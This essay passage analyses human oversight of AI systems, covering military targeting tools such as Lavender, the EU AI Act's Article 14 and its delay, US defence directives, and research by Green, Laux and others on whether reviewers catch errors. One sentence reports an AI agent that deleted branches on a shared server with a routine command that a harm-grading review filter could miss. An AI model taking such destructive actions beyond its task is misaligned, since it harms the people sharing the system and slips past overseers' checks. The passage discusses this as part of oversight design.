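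In a hypothetical case, a suspected junior militant lives with ten relatives, and there is a 10 percent chance that he is a civilian. A suspected commander is in a building with 100 other people, and the chance of a mistake is 2 percent. If a strike kills everyone, the expected deaths from mistaken identity are 0.10 × 11, or 1.1, for the junior suspect and 0.02 × 101, or about 2, for the commander. The commander's file deserves more attention, but only about twice as much if an hour's work is equally likely to expose a mistake in either file. Spending ten hours on the commander and 20 seconds on the junior suspect would give the commander's file 1,800 times as much.

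The army had some reason to spend more effort on commanders than on lower-ranking targets. Planners accepted more bystander deaths to kill a commander, so a mistake about one could be worse, and some of the analysts' effort went into locating him. But neither reason comes close to justifying how much less care the army took to confirm the identities of lower-ranking targets.

Reviewers of AI agents can grade commands by potential harm and save their attention for those that delete, publish or pay, but the grading can fail. The agent that deleted branches on a shared server used a routine command, which a filter for unusual commands might have put in the lowest grade. Checking a random sample of low-grade cases would give some protection against such mistakes. Important cases should also go to a reviewer who isn't tired.

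### What the rules require

Few of these safeguards appear in government rules. The European Union comes closest with Article 14 of its AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

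Most of these requirements do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline, and postponed the obligations for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14.

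The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could adopt a tool like Lavender without complying with Article 14, the Act's human oversight requirement. Even where the article applies, it requires that people be able to catch mistakes but doesn't set a minimum detection rate. A company could meet much of it with a clear screen, a training course and a stop button, without ever finding out whether its reviewers notice mistakes.

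The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing and training. It bans no type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official explanation that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every case. That flexibility is reasonable for a policy that has to cover both missile defence and ground attack, but it leaves no specific standard that an officer could be found to have failed.

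The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably would not cover a database that rates people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets should itself count as part of a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would move in that direction by extending the directive to mission planning, which one analyst in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change". The Senate committee's draft defines "judgment" more fully. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it includes supervision, the ability to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would make an audit possible.

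On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement appears to be public.

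Israel's procedure is stricter than the American directive in one respect, since it applies to intelligence tools and forbids relying on them alone. The IDF requires an analyst to examine the sources behind a suggestion from the Gospel, and additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could apparently comply just by rereading the records the software used. The published summary requires two people to agree, but it contains no limit on caseload, no minimum examination and no test of how many mistakes the analyst or the approving officer catches. The unpublished procedure may be more demanding, and if it is, publishing the stricter parts would help the military's case more than another denial.

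Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. It was a briefing for informal UN exchanges on military AI, which governments and other participants held in Geneva in June 2026. One of its conditions is that a system's speed and scale stay within its users' cognitive capacities, which would in effect cap nominations, though the briefing sets no number. It also argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. That is a good answer to the officer who said there was no time to incriminate every target, at least where the army itself set the pace. But these were only recommendations, and by late 2026 no binding UN rule governed software like Lavender.

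Some soldiers are drafting their own procedures because formal doctrine has not yet provided them. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five drafts for individual units.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The American researcher Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people's ability to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the research Green reviewed suggested that people mostly could not do this.

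Green argues that rules requiring a person's approval don't work, and that they also reassure the public and make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system it might otherwise have had to reject. When the system then does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision. Green proposes that an agency first show that it should be using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could proceed only after the public has had a chance to review that evidence.

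The Lavender case fits Green's argument well. The Israeli military answers nearly every criticism of its tools by pointing to the analyst and the commander, and the public has no evidence of how many mistakes either of them catches. Green's remedy is harder to apply because armies will not open a targeting tool to public comment. They could, however, show its test results to a parliamentary committee or an inspector with security clearance.

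Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people have roles in these systems beyond improving accuracy, such as taking responsibility for a decision, explaining it or slowing it down. They agree with Green that lawmakers too often "slap a human in" without deciding what the person is for. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, builds on their criticism in *The End of the Loop* (2026), objecting that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement and distracts from choices made earlier. The phrase is also vague. A driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the loop includes steering, but only supervises it if the loop covers speed alone. DiNapoli would keep human control as the goal and build it in at several stages, from development to use.

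In a 2023 article on the EU's AI Act, Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and argues that institutions should be designed to distrust them. Planted errors and audits are ways to do this. Laux's approach seems the best reply to Green, because it keeps the reviewer but makes the organisation prove that the reviewer is useful.

Later experiments have mostly supported Green's pessimism. In a 2024 study for the European Commission, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. Anthropic's testers did no better. But the judges in the bail study probably imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the risk score alone would have. People can improve on a machine in some settings, which is a reason to demand evidence for each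 setting, as Green does, rather than give up on reviewers altogether.

### Precautions that do not depend on the reviewer

If the person approving targets is unreliable, it makes sense to reduce the number of mistakes that reach them. Wolf observes that legal writing about tools like Lavender has concentrated on the operator's time, knowledge and biases, and proposes precautions at earlier stages. An army can choose a slower method of classifying people if it produces fewer false nominations, and it can raise the threshold for nominating someone. It can drop misleading features, such as a change of address during an evacuation. It can also try to locate a man by recognising his face instead of tracking a phone that someone else may be carrying.

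Wolf illustrates the last choice with a system in which 99 percent of the people who fully match the target profile are real targets, but only half of all real targets fully match it. If Gaza had 30,000 militants, the system would nominate about 15,000 of them and 150 civilians at this strict threshold. The reported list of 37,000 would still contain 2,960 mistakes after the voice check in the earlier example. On these figures, the strict threshold without a reviewer would put far fewer civilians at risk than the loose threshold with one. It would also miss 15,000 militants, a military disadvantage that Wolf says a commander must weigh. The 99 percent figure is an illustration, and no one has shown that Lavender could reach it at any threshold.

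These precautions aren't weakened by fatigue or by a habit of trusting the machine, as a human reviewer's judgment can be. Wolf still regards human oversight as essential, because early precautions reduce mistakes but don't eliminate them. The precautions are also easy to reverse, so lowering the threshold needs separate approval from someone who has seen the error rate among the people it would add.
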